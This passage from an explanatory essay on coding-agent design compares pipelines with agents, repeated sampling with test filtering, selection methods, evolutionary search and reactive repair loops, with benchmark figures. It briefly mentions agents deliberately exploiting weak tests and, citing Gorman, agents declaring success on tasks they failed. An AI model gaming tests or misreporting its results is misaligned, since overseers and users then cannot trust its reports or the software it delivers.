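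This refinement raised PatchPilot's score on SWE-bench Lite from 41.67% to 45.33%. With the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Agentless resolved 40.67% and the agent OpenHands 41.67%. PatchPilot cost $0.97 per issue, compared with $1.12 for Agentless and $2.14 for OpenHands. On SWE-bench Verified, PatchPilot led OpenHands by three issues out of 500, which is too small a lead to be strong evidence that it is better.

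Li and colleagues also claim that their workflow, PatchPilot, is more stable than OpenHands. They ran both systems three times with GPT-4o on 45 issues that each had resolved before. PatchPilot resolved 30, 32 and 35 of them, and OpenHands resolved 15, 20 and 21. Three runs are too few to show that one system varies less than the other, but PatchPilot clearly did better with this model and cost less than half as much.

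PatchPilot behaves in a more goal-directed way than Agentless because it can recover from a wrong diagnosis and return to the same target, though it does this by following a rule that people wrote. The model has some freedom within the steps, where it can search the code and writes a short plan before each patch, so PatchPilot is not a pure pipeline.

### Pipelines and agents with the same model

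A comparison between a pipeline and an agent is hard to interpret if they use different models, so each row below gives one model's SWE-bench Verified results in a pipeline and as an agent. The first row comes from Xia and colleagues, the second from *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), and the rest from the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025).

| Model | Pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 23.2% |
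| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 50.8% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.4% | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 36.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8% | 54.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.2% | 72.7% |

The pipeline was ahead with GPT-4o, but far behind with the best models of mid-2025. In the last five rows, however, the pipeline was at a disadvantage because it had to submit a single patch without running any tests, while the agents could test their work. A complete pipeline would therefore probably have narrowed the gap of more than 20 points for Claude Sonnet 4. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, also warns that such results often come from runs with different retry limits and reasoning settings.

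Some older models did badly as agents because they could barely use tools. *Beyond Outcomes* (2026) lists a score of 42.2 for DeepSeek-R1 in Agentless and 2.0 in SWE-agent. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the same model kept writing its tool requests in the wrong format. Pipelines don't need the model to use tools, so they lost some of their early lead once developers trained their models to use them.

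*Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) classified the entries on SWE-bench Verified up to July 2025 by who controlled the order of work. The best pipeline without an agent resolved 50.8% of the issues, while the best single agent that chose its own steps resolved 73.2%. The top entry resolved 75.2%, using stages that people had put in a fixed order and agents that worked freely within each stage. It also used several of the strongest models of the time, so its lead can't be credited to the fixed order.

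A later hybrid allows a closer comparison. *XFlow* (2026) describes a system for writing workflow rules as a program instead of relying on an agent to follow them from a prompt. Adding it to mini-SWE-agent raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 77.4% to 79.8%, a gain of twelve issues that could be partly luck.

### Pipeline steps as training for an agent

Kimi-Dev, a 72-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and several universities, has the best score for a pure pipeline in these sources, 60.4%. Yang and colleagues trained it to do the separate steps of a pipeline in two roles, fixing bugs and writing tests. In the reinforcement learning stage, they rewarded a patch only if it passed all the correct tests, and a test only if it failed before the correct repair and passed after it.

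To resolve an issue, Kimi-Dev writes 40 patches and 40 tests. It scores each patch by adding the share of failing tests that the patch fixes to the share of passing tests that it doesn't break, then chooses the patch with the highest score. With one patch and one test, the model resolved 48.0% of the issues.

The team then turned the same model into an agent by training it on 5,016 trajectories of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working in SWE-agent. The agent resolved 48.6% of the issues in a single attempt, almost the same share as the pipeline with one patch and one test. But repeated attempts helped the agent more. At least one of ten agent attempts succeeded on 74.0% of the issues, while the pipeline needed 30 attempts to reach 73.8%.

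After the earlier pipeline training, the model needed about 8 million tokens of agent trajectories to match the best result that the original base model reached with about 400 million. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) similarly reports that training on pipeline-style repairs improved a model's results as an agent.

The model never chose its next step in the pipeline, so this training can't have taught it to organise a job. It taught the model to find faults, edit code and check its own reasoning, and these skills seem to account for most of an agent's success on bug reports. Yang and colleagues counted the agent's repairs that were correct after its first edit, before it had rerun any tests. There were 605 over three runs of the benchmark, and the rest of the agent's work raised the total by only 113. Recovering from setbacks therefore mattered, but much less than getting the first repair right.

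No pure pipeline in these comparisons comes close to Claude Opus 5's score on SWE-bench Verified in the minimal agent loop. But none of the comparisons includes a full pipeline with a model that strong, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the loop. Moonshot AI has also moved towards agents, and advertises on its Kimi website that the later Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 sub-agents without a predefined workflow.

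### Which tasks have a stable shape

A pipeline works well when its designers can specify the intermediate results before they see the job. A bug report about an existing program nearly always calls for a location, an edit and a test. Upgrading a library in 300 similar files, translating functions one at a time and writing tests for existing code are similarly predictable. Pipelines also work better when a program can check each result before the next step uses it.

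An agent loop can make a model worse at writing small, well-specified pieces of code. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model on writing single methods. The model scored 66.57 without the loop, 39.62 with a loop limited to ten steps, and 63.51 with a limit of 75 steps. A 7-billion-parameter model, however, did better with the loop.

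Bug reports vary more than the success of Agentless suggests. Agentless kept up with closed-source agents when the report contained some clue to the fault's location, but fell behind them when there was none. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds that all used GPT-4o on SWE-bench Lite. Together they resolved 184 issues, but the best resolved 147, and only 52 were resolved by all five. Some of this variation is chance, but it also suggests that no single procedure suits every bug.

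The currency job would be even harder, because it affects seven parts of the shop and Agentless keeps only three files by default. If a version that kept more files had an independent 80% chance of finding each part, it would find all seven only about 21% of the time.

Building a new system removes most of what the pipeline depends on. A new online shop, for example, has no files to narrow down, no fault to reproduce and no regression tests. The pipeline's designers could still prescribe an order, such as specification, design, code and then tests, but Parnas and Clements observed that details which emerge during coding often invalidate the design. The pipeline would then need rules for when to return to each earlier stage and what to keep. People can write such rules if they have built many similar systems, as a company that has set up hundreds of online shops would have. For an unfamiliar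 system, these decisions have to be made during the work, usually by the model if not by a person.

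## Massive sampling and test-based filtering

Agentless writes 40 patches for each bug and picks one by testing and voting. Other systems have generated thousands or even millions of candidate programs for one problem. Massive sampling is the practical method most similar to the machine that writes out every possible string until a verifier accepts one. A language model's guesses are far better than random strings, so a correct program can turn up within a feasible number of attempts.

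### AlphaCode

The best-known early system of this kind competed in programming contests. A contest problem explains in several paragraphs what a program must do, and usually includes one or two examples of an input with the correct output. Contestants submit programs to a server, which runs them on hidden tests with a time limit. A solution can take over a hundred lines, and it often needs an efficient algorithm. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, describe how their system worked:

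1. The team trained a language model on 715 gigabytes of public code, and then on right and wrong solutions to about 13,000 contest problems.
2. For each new problem, the model wrote up to a million programs. To make them more varied, the scaffold asked for half in Python and half in C++ and put random labels in the prompt, such as a difficulty rating or the name of a technique.
3. An ordinary program ran every candidate on the examples in the problem statement and threw out those that failed, which was about 99% of them. For roughly a tenth of the problems, no candidate passed.
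4. Thousands of candidates could still remain. A second model wrote extra test inputs, and the system grouped together the candidates that gave identical outputs on all of them.
5. The system submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group, up to a limit of ten.

Starting with the largest group worked best in the team's tests, perhaps because programs can be wrong in many ways while correct ones tend to behave alike.

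In ten simulated contests with more than 5,000 participants each, about 54% of participants did better than AlphaCode on average. It was the first computer system to be competitive with human contestants. On a separate set of problems, increasing the number of samples per problem from a thousand to a million raised the share AlphaCode solved from 21.0% to 34.2%.

The model wrote each program in one pass, without running it or seeing any of the others. The system discarded any program that failed the examples and didn't use the failure to guide another attempt. The model may have planned within a single program, for example by choosing an algorithm before writing the first line. But people had already written a precise specification with worked examples, for a problem they knew had a solution. The mug shop's owner, by contrast, has asked only for dollars to work and hasn't given an example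 of a correct refund.

### What more attempts can do

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 0.01, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one correct program, and three hundred give 95%. If p is 0.0001, a hundred attempts give only a 1% chance, and if p is zero, more attempts don't help.

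Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of many sampled solutions is correct. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured it with up to 10,000 samples per problem. Since p, the chance that a single sample is correct, isn't known beforehand, they drew N samples for each problem and counted the correct ones, C. The chance that k of these samples, chosen at random, include a correct one is 1 − C(N − C, k) / C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two correct samples out of ten, for example, the chance for three attempts is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

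Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. None of the eight Pythia models, which had seen less code in training, solved any problems even with 10,000 attempts. For most of the other models, the share of problems solved at least once rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of attempts grew tenfold. A mixture of easy and hard problems can produce this pattern. If a benchmark has equal numbers of problems with a one in ten, one in a hundred, one in a thousand and so on chance of being solved per attempt, each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve roughly one more group.

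### A program with 200 parts

Contest programs are short, and a sampled program is much less likely to be correct when it is longer. Suppose a program has 200 independent parts, and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. The whole program is then right with probability 0.9^200, or about once in 1.4 billion samples. But if a test can check each part alone, the system can keep the parts that pass and regenerate only the others. Each part then takes 1/0.9 attempts on average, so the whole program takes about 222.

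| Chance that a part is right | Whole programs needed on average | Single parts needed on average if tests can check each alone |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4 billion | 222 |
| 95% | 28,500 | 211 |
| 99% | 7.5 | 202 |
| 99.9% | 1.2 | 200 |

The planning in this approach consists of splitting the software into testable parts. A person, program or model has to find a way to test each part, specify its interface, and consider how the parts will fit together before any of them exists.

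If a program is split into parts badly, it can fail no matter how many versions of each part are sampled. If the specification for the shop's orders table leaves out the currency, no version of the refund code can always pay out the right sum, so p is zero for that part. If the specification instead defines every order total as a number with no currency, all 200 parts could pass their own tests while the sales report still adds dollars to euros.

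The table also shows that a better model has less need to split the program into parts. If each part has a 99% chance of being correct, sampling seven or eight whole programs would be enough, provided a test can identify the correct one. The parts of a real program also aren't independent. A model that chooses a sensible way to store amounts of money in the first file will probably use it in the rest, so whole programs should succeed more often than the table implies. One would also expect this consistency from a model that plans.

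### Sampling whole agent runs

*Large Language Monkeys* reports that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt per issue. With 250 attempts per issue, at least one attempt was correct for 56% of the issues. The best system at the time resolved 43% with a single attempt.

Each sample in Brown and colleagues' experiment was a full agent run, so the result isn't evidence that sampling can replace an agent. The model used tools to move through the code and edit it over many rounds, and the researchers counted the whole trajectory as one attempt. Their experiment shows what happens when a system runs a fairly weak agent 250 times. The issues were also small, since each required changes to only one file.

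If every issue had the same 15.9% chance of success per attempt, 250 attempts would have resolved practically all of them. The 44% that remained unresolved must have had much lower chances. An issue with even a 1% chance would fail all 250 attempts only about 8% of the time, so the agent probably had almost no chance of fixing most of these issues. Repeated attempts help much more when an agent is unreliable than when it lacks knowledge or takes the wrong approach.

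A few extra attempts could still be good value. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model resolved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while a single attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same scaffold resolved 26.7% for $51.

All these figures depend on someone recognising the correct attempt. Brown and colleagues used the benchmark's own hidden tests, which a programmer with a new bug doesn't have. For 11.3% of the issues, those tests sometimes gave different results for the same patch, though excluding these issues made little difference to the overall result. On mathematics problems, where the team had no such tests, the selection methods barely improved with more samples. Voting, for example, can't find a correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share of problems for which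 voting or a scoring model picked the right answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

### The limit set by imperfect tests

Tests that sometimes accept wrong programs limit what sampling can achieve. Suppose 10% of samples are correct and always pass, and 5% of the wrong ones also pass. Out of 1,000 samples, 100 correct programs and 45 wrong ones pass, so 69% of the accepted programs are correct. A million samples would produce a thousand times as many of both, so the share would still be 69%.

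If a fraction p of sampled programs are correct and a fraction f of the wrong ones pass the tests, the share of accepted programs that are correct is p / (p + (1 − p)f). In the example, better tests that accept only 0.5% of wrong programs would raise this share from 69% to 96%. With the original tests and a weaker model that is right only 1% of the time, the share would be 17%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on two collections of short Python exercises. They accepted any program that passed the original tests, then checked it against a much larger set of tests. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. For some models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of sampling against the original tests would let those models match that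 accuracy.

One exercise asks for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model's function also cut off the decimals, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Programs like this pass by accident, which is a different problem from agents deliberately exploiting weak tests.

A program accepted after several attempts can be less trustworthy than one accepted on the first. Stroebl and colleagues explain this with a simple mathematical model, using figures from Llama 3.1 8B. About 58% of the exercises are easy for Llama, and each attempt at one is correct 87% of the time. On the other 42%, an attempt is correct 13% of the time. The tests accept a quarter of the wrong programs, so an accepted program is correct 96% of the time on an easy exercise but only 37% of the time on a hard one. Programs for easy exercises are rarely rejected twice in a row,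 so after two rejections there is a 97% chance that the exercise is hard. A program that passes on the third attempt is therefore more likely to be wrong than right.

The team also assigned a penalty for accepting a wrong program. When this penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even if the attempts themselves carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts. The error rate rose much more slowly for some models than for others, and the team couldn't explain why. Businesses that handle payments have reason to take the higher penalties seriously, because a wrong refund costs more than a missing feature.

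### Selection by people's rules or by the model's own checks

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a hand-built selection procedure with a model that learned to check its own programs. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a contest for school students with six problems, each divided into separately scored subtasks. Contestants can submit 50 programs per problem.

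OpenAI entered its o1-ioi system in the 2024 contest. The system generated 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask, using a version of the problem statement that left out the other subtasks. The model then wrote random test inputs and programs to check that they were valid, and the system grouped the candidates by their outputs, as AlphaCode had. It ranked the groups with a scoring formula that OpenAI had tuned on earlier contests and submitted candidates in turn, starting with the hardest subtask.

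The system scored 213 of 600 points, about the middle of the field. Fifty random submissions per problem would have earned 156 points on average, so the selection procedure added nearly 60. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the score would have been 362, just above the gold medal threshold. The model had therefore written the programs needed for a gold medal, but the selection procedure didn't select enough of them.

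OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer model with more reinforcement learning training. The researchers generated about 1,000 samples per problem, each from the full statement with all its subtasks, and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. These submissions scored 396. While solving a problem, o3 often wrote a second, slower but simpler program and compared the two programs' outputs on small inputs, though nobody had programmed it to do this.

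OpenAI concludes that the checks o3 learned in training were "more than adequate" as a replacement for the hand-built procedure. They may well have been, but o3 was also a better programmer, and the paper doesn't report its score without the checks. People still set the rule for choosing the 50 submissions. Much of the checking clearly moved from the scaffold in o1-ioi to the model's own trajectory in o3. Writing a slow program to help test a fast one later is planning, unless it had simply become a habit in training.

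A result from the following year is evidence that hand-built selection still had a lot to offer. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, on the problems of the 2025 contest. Their system, GenCluster, generated 5,000 programs per subtask and grouped them by their outputs. It then held a tournament in which the model compared programs from different groups, with ten matches for each group. The system kept to the limit of 50 submissions and reached a gold medal score. With the same 5,000 programs per subtask, the choice of selection method made a large difference:

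| How the system chose its submissions | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Longest written reasoning | 277 |
| Random | 300 |
| Largest groups first | 300 |
| Groups whose outputs were most common | 314 |
| Tournament | 447 |

In GenCluster's tests, AlphaCode's rule of starting with the largest group did no better than chance, possibly because correct programs are so rare on hard problems that the largest groups are wrong. Choosing the program with the longest reasoning, which resembles the rule OpenAI used with o3, did worse than chance. That rule did help GenCluster when used to pick a program to represent each group in the tournament. A selection rule that works in one system may therefore fail in another.

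GenCluster is strong evidence that sampling remained useful after models learned to check their own work, but it also relied on reasoning. Each candidate came from a model that could write up to 120,000 tokens, most of them reasoning. The three other models that Samadi and colleagues tried couldn't reach gold with 5,000 programs per subtask, even without a submission limit. The contest's organisers had also divided the problems into subtasks and supplied a grader that reported each submission's score.

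Selection can also use tests chosen to tell the candidates apart, as in the search for the shop's tax bug. In *S*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) have a model write inputs on which two candidate programs are likely to behave differently. The system runs both programs on those inputs, and the model chooses between them based on the results. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 47.4% of a set of contest problems with one attempt, 55.9% with a vote among 16 samples, and 70.1% with the full method. The full method also gave each sample up to two rounds of debugging, so better selection explains only part of the gain.

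### Evolutionary search

Independent sampling discards whatever was good about a failed attempt. In evolutionary search, a model instead modifies programs that have already done well. A prominent example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, has a language model alter some of the better ones, and runs an evaluator to score the results. High-scoring programs join the population, and the cycle repeats. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that the system keeps different kinds of programs so that it doesn't just produce variations of one early success.

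A graded score can greatly reduce the search for a correct 200-part program. Suppose a first draft has 20 wrong parts, and the evaluator reports only how many parts are right. The system rewrites one random part at a time, gets it right 90% of the time, and keeps the change only if the score rises. With i parts still wrong, an edit succeeds with probability 0.9 × i/200. Adding the expected number of edits for each fix, from i = 20 down to 1, gives about 800 edits, compared with 1.4 billion whole programs under a test that only accepts or rejects. The system doesn't need to plan which part to fix, because each correct fix raises the score.

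Whoever wrote the evaluator has therefore done much of the work that would otherwise take planning. AlphaEvolve has succeeded in areas where a program can measure progress. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data centre scheduling, circuit design and faster matrix multiplication among its successes. The method doesn't seem to depend on anything secret, since *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

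Setting the target can be hard even for experts. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that specialists spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often learned what they should have asked for only after seeing early results. For the shop, an evaluator that measures how fast the product page loads would be easy to write, but one that checks whether dollars work everywhere would be much harder.

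### Sampling on top of agents in 2026

By 2026, researchers were mostly using repeated sampling to improve agents' results rather than to replace agents. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *SWE-Replay*, ran an agent ten times on each issue and chose a patch with a procedure like Agentless's. They compared starting every run from scratch with branching about half of the later runs from the middle of an earlier one. They favored branching points where the agent had read an unusual combination of files or reasoned at length, and excluded runs whose final patch broke existing tests.

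With Gemini 3 Pro in mini-SWE-agent, ten fresh runs resolved 75.4% of SWE-bench Verified at $2.88 per issue. Branching resolved 75.6% at $2.38 per issue. The difference of one issue in 500 is negligible, but the 17% saving is useful. The scaffold can return to a promising point and search from there without predicting where each branch will lead. On a subset of 50 issues, Ding and Zhang also had a language model judge which steps were worth returning to. This resolved 27 issues, compared with 28 when steps were chosen at random and 30 with their own rule. These differences are too small to rank the three methods, but using the judge more than doubled the cost.

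*TEX* (Gokul, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) lets parallel agents learn from one another's results. Four agents each write a patch and a test for the same bug. The system runs every test on every patch and shows each agent how its patch and test did against the others. An agent whose test rejects all four patches has reason to suspect that its test is wrong. The agents then revise their work, for three rounds in total.

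Extra runs helped much more with writing tests than with repairing bugs. On a benchmark for tests that reproduce a bug, the success rate rose from 77.4% to 86.4%. On 433 issues from SWE-bench Verified, the share of correct patches rose only from 57.8% to 59.8%, about nine issues, at twelve times the cost of a single agent. Gokul and colleagues ran each setting once, so some of that gain could be luck. They also note that the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, scores 64.9% in mini-SWE-agent, where it can use a command line. Better tools therefore probably helped more than the extra runs.

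Before any revision, at least one of the four patches was correct for 68.4% of the issues, so choosing well among them could have added more than ten points. But results from other agents help only if they make different mistakes, and Gokul and colleagues warn that cross-checking can reinforce a shared blind spot. If all four agents left refunds out of both their patches and their tests, all 16 results could be passes even though dollar refunds were still wrong.

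## Execution feedback without lookahead

AlphaCode discarded a program as soon as it failed an example. But a failed test also contains information about what went wrong, and a scaffold can pass this on to the model. The simplest version works like this:

1. Run the tests in a fixed order and stop at the first failure.
2. Show the model the error message and the code that produced it.
3. Apply the model's edit.
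4. Start again at step 1, and finish when every test passes or the budget runs out.

The model keeps no notes and has no access to later tests in the list, so the system reacts only to the latest feedback. Ordinary coding agents can also consult their trajectory and think ahead.

Suppose someone has written tests for dollar support in the mug shop's cart, card payments, invoices and refunds, and the loop takes them in that order. To pass the first three, the model converts each euro price at the current exchange rate. The refund test then buys a $15 mug at $1.20 per euro, changes the rate to $1.50 and requests a refund, and the shop pays out $18.75. The model must then store the currency and the amount paid with each order, and perhaps rewrite some of the invoice code. A programmer who had considered refunds at the start would have avoided the rewriting but might well have ended up with the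 same design. The reactive method took a little more work, and it relied on the planning that went into the refund test.

### Restarting an agent on the same prompt

In 2025 the software engineer Geoffrey Huntley described a loop that restarts a whole coding agent instead of asking a model for one repair. He called it Ralph, after the naive and eager boy in *The Simpsons*. The Pragmatic Engineer's *what is loop engineering* quotes the technique in its purest form, a single line for the command line:

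`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

This loop sends the contents of a prompt file to Claude Code, waits for the agent to finish, and repeats indefinitely. Each pass starts a new conversation, so the agent can learn what earlier passes did only from the files they left behind. The advantage is that every pass starts with the full instructions, which can be lost when a long conversation is summarized.

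The outer loop doesn't compare possible futures, but the agent inside it can plan at any length and leave a plan file for the next pass. People also do some of the planning. A summary of Huntley's post, *Ralph Wiggum as a Software Engineer* (2026), describes a person refining the prompt between passes based on how the agent failed. Osmani's *Self-Improving Coding Agents* describes the key idea as breaking development into many small tasks, which the agent takes one at a time. If one of those tasks is "store the currency with each order", whoever wrote the list has made the most important decision in the currency job.

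Huntley claims that Ralph, a method he invented, could replace most outsourcing at most companies for software built from scratch, but this is his opinion rather than an experimental result. He also admits that the method has defects and calls it "deterministically bad in an undeterministic world".

### An older argument about reacting and planning

AI researchers had a similar argument in the 1980s. The usual view was that a robot or program should make a plan and then execute it. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) presented a program that played a video game by continually deciding what to do now. The program's behaviour looked planned, although it had no explicit model of the world. Marcel Schoppers proposed a more systematic approach called a universal plan, which specifies in advance what a robot should do in every possible situation, so the robot only has to look up the right action.

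In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg objected that such a plan would usually be far too large. A robot with n yes-or-no sensors can face 2^n situations, which is about a million for 20 sensors and a trillion for 40. Compressing the table into an electronic circuit doesn't generally help, because there are far more possible plans than small circuits, and most plans need a circuit with roughly 2^n components. But most possible plans are useless, and a useful one may be regular enough to fit into a small circuit. Ginsberg accepted that this could happen but thought Schoppers had yet to show that it would.

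Ginsberg argued that no universal plan could feasibly stack nine blocks to spell "fruitcake". Chapman's reply, *Penguins Can Make Cake*, describes Blockhead, a program similar to Pengi that solves this problem efficiently. It argues that plans aren't necessary for activity, and aren't necessarily useful either. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defends universal plans as a way to trade storage space for speed, since a robot can respond faster if it has stored its reactions.

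*Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) distinguishes plans that cover every situation from plans that cover only some and mainly store the results of earlier planning. An agent can therefore benefit from someone else's earlier lookahead, as a language model does when it picks up good habits from programmers' code.

Ginsberg did not object to preparing an agent for all the reasonably likely situations, but he thought it would then have to replan when something unlikely happened or be limited to what its designers foresaw. If he is right, a reactive coding agent should write familiar kinds of software much better than unusual ones.

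### How repairs change the odds

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps without an error. If feedback then catches and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and the chance of finishing without one rises to 90% (0.999^100).

| Steps in the job | No repairs | Nine errors in ten repaired | 99 errors in 100 repaired |
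|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 37% |

If the rate of lasting errors falls tenfold, an agent can complete a job ten times as long with about the same chance of success. This is the best argument for the reactive method, because better tests can reduce the error rate that much even if the model plans no further ahead.

The table assumes that errors are independent and that feedback is equally good at every step. Suppose instead that 95 of the 100 steps have perfect tests and the other five have none. If the model gets each of those five right 99% of the time, the job succeeds 95% of the time. If they are difficult decisions that it gets right only 80% of the time, the job succeeds 33% of the time, and improving the tests for the other 95 steps wouldn't help. The decision to store each order's currency could easily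 be one of those five.

Uncaught errors can also make later steps fail. Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, argues that agents often declare success on tasks they have failed, and that the errors then compound through dependent tasks. Gorman, who trains programmers, concludes that reliable long unsupervised runs are highly improbable. His post gives reasons to suspect this problem but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

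### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord applied similar arithmetic to test results from METR, a research organisation that compares AI agents with people on tasks of different lengths. He found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a person fitted the results fairly well. An agent would then have a half-life, so one that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

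Ord took this as indirect evidence that the tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which have to succeed, and that agents weren't good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did better on long tasks. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded about 0.4% of the time on 12-hour tasks, which are eight half-lives long, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

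Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, in which the chance of completing a task of length t is exp(−(t/λ)^κ). Here λ sets the time scale, and κ determines how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. A person or model that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete 0.4% of eight-hour tasks if κ were 1, 9% if it were 0.6, and 22% if it were 0.37.

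These estimates persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate and conclude, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), that agents' failure rates probably fall during a task. Hamilton had suggested that people's lower κ might reflect better error correction, but warned that the data were limited and that METR's own curve fitted them about equally well.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves of this kind can't reveal what happens within a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task but only a 10% chance for a hard one. The agent then succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. It appears much less likely to fail in the second hour than in the first, although the failure rate never changes within any task. Ord had raised this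 possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

Repeated runs of the same task give better evidence. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task, which is 41% of the time in the example. A pair of successful short runs should be less common than a successful long run if the failure rate falls during a task, and more common if it rises.

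Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. Five leading models in an older release of the data showed signs of a rising rate, as did nine of ten leading models in a newer release. None of those ten did when Zhao kept only the tasks whose human times were measured rather than estimated. The test also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on for longer. If long tasks are harder per hour, they would produce the same pattern. So neither Ord's original reading nor the later one is good evidence of how well agents recover from mistakes.

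### When fixing the next failure is enough

The reactive method needs fast tests, because it may run them hundreds of times. Fixing 40 failures one by one takes 40 minutes of waiting if the tests take a minute, and 40 hours if they take an hour. It also needs specific error messages. "The refund should be $15.00 but was $18.75" is much more useful than "one test failed". Above all, the tests have to be complete, since the agent stops as soon as they pass.

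Edits have to be reversible too, because an agent working this way discovers a mistake by making it. A wrong refund on a test copy of the shop does no harm, but on the live site the money goes to a customer.

Finally, the parts of the program have to be fairly separate, so that repairing one doesn't keep breaking others. Suppose the program starts with F failures, and each repair causes r new ones on average. The expected number of repairs is then F + Fr + Fr² + …, which equals F/(1 − r) if r is below 1 and is infinite otherwise. For 20 initial failures, this is about 22 repairs if r is 0.1, 40 if r is 0.5, and 200 if r is 0.9.

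Two bugs in shared code can keep the loop going forever. Suppose a sticker costs $1.344 after conversion. The invoice has to show $1.34, but the sales report needs the exact amount so its monthly total is right, and both use the same conversion function. The model makes the function round its result, which fixes the invoice and breaks the report. It then removes the rounding, which fixes the report and breaks the invoice. The solution is to convert in one function and round in another, but the model has to consider both requirements together to find it.

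Ginsberg's example of the same trap is a baby who keeps moving the first of two blocks while a robot fetches the second. A person would soon try something new, such as carrying both blocks at once. An agent that can read its own trajectory may notice the repetition, and a scaffold like LivePlan can detect it with a simple rule. Escaping a cycle therefore takes memory and a change of approach, but not necessarily lookahead.

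The loop can also produce code that passes every test while the design gets worse. If the model fixes each failure involving dollars by adding a special case, the shop's code might end up with 30 special cases across twelve files. When the owner asks for Swiss francs, somebody has to find all 30. The tests also may not catch a choice that causes problems only later, such as leaving the currency out of the orders table.

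### Repairing a program or starting again

After a program fails, a system can spend money on repairing it or on a new attempt. If both cost the same, repair is better only if it is more likely to succeed than a new attempt would be after that failure. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem in half of a set and a 10% chance of solving each problem in the other half. After a failure, there is a 90% chance that the problem is one of the hard ones, so a new attempt has only an 18% chance of success. Repair therefore has to succeed more than 18% of the time to be the better choice, even though first attempts succeed 50% of the time on average.

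Theo Olausson and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and another model on short programming problems. With the same amount of compute, repair often gave only modest gains over new attempts, and sometimes none. It worked better when a stronger model or a person explained what was wrong, so the models' main difficulty seems to have been diagnosing their own mistakes. Those models are now several generations old.

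Later agents benefited from longer runs. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, first on other models' successful trajectories and then with rewards for patches that passed the tests. They raised the limit on its runs from 25 turns to 150, where a turn is one action and its result. The share of SWE-bench Verified issues it resolved rose considerably, to 61.4%, but levelled off after about 125 turns. The agent could use the extra turns to read more code as well as to run more tests, so the improvement can't be attributed to feedback alone.

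New attempts still helped at that point. At least one of eight runs was correct for 76.2% of the issues, and a second model that predicted test results chose a correct patch for 70.8%. However, eight runs used far more compute than one, so this comparison doesn't hold compute equal.

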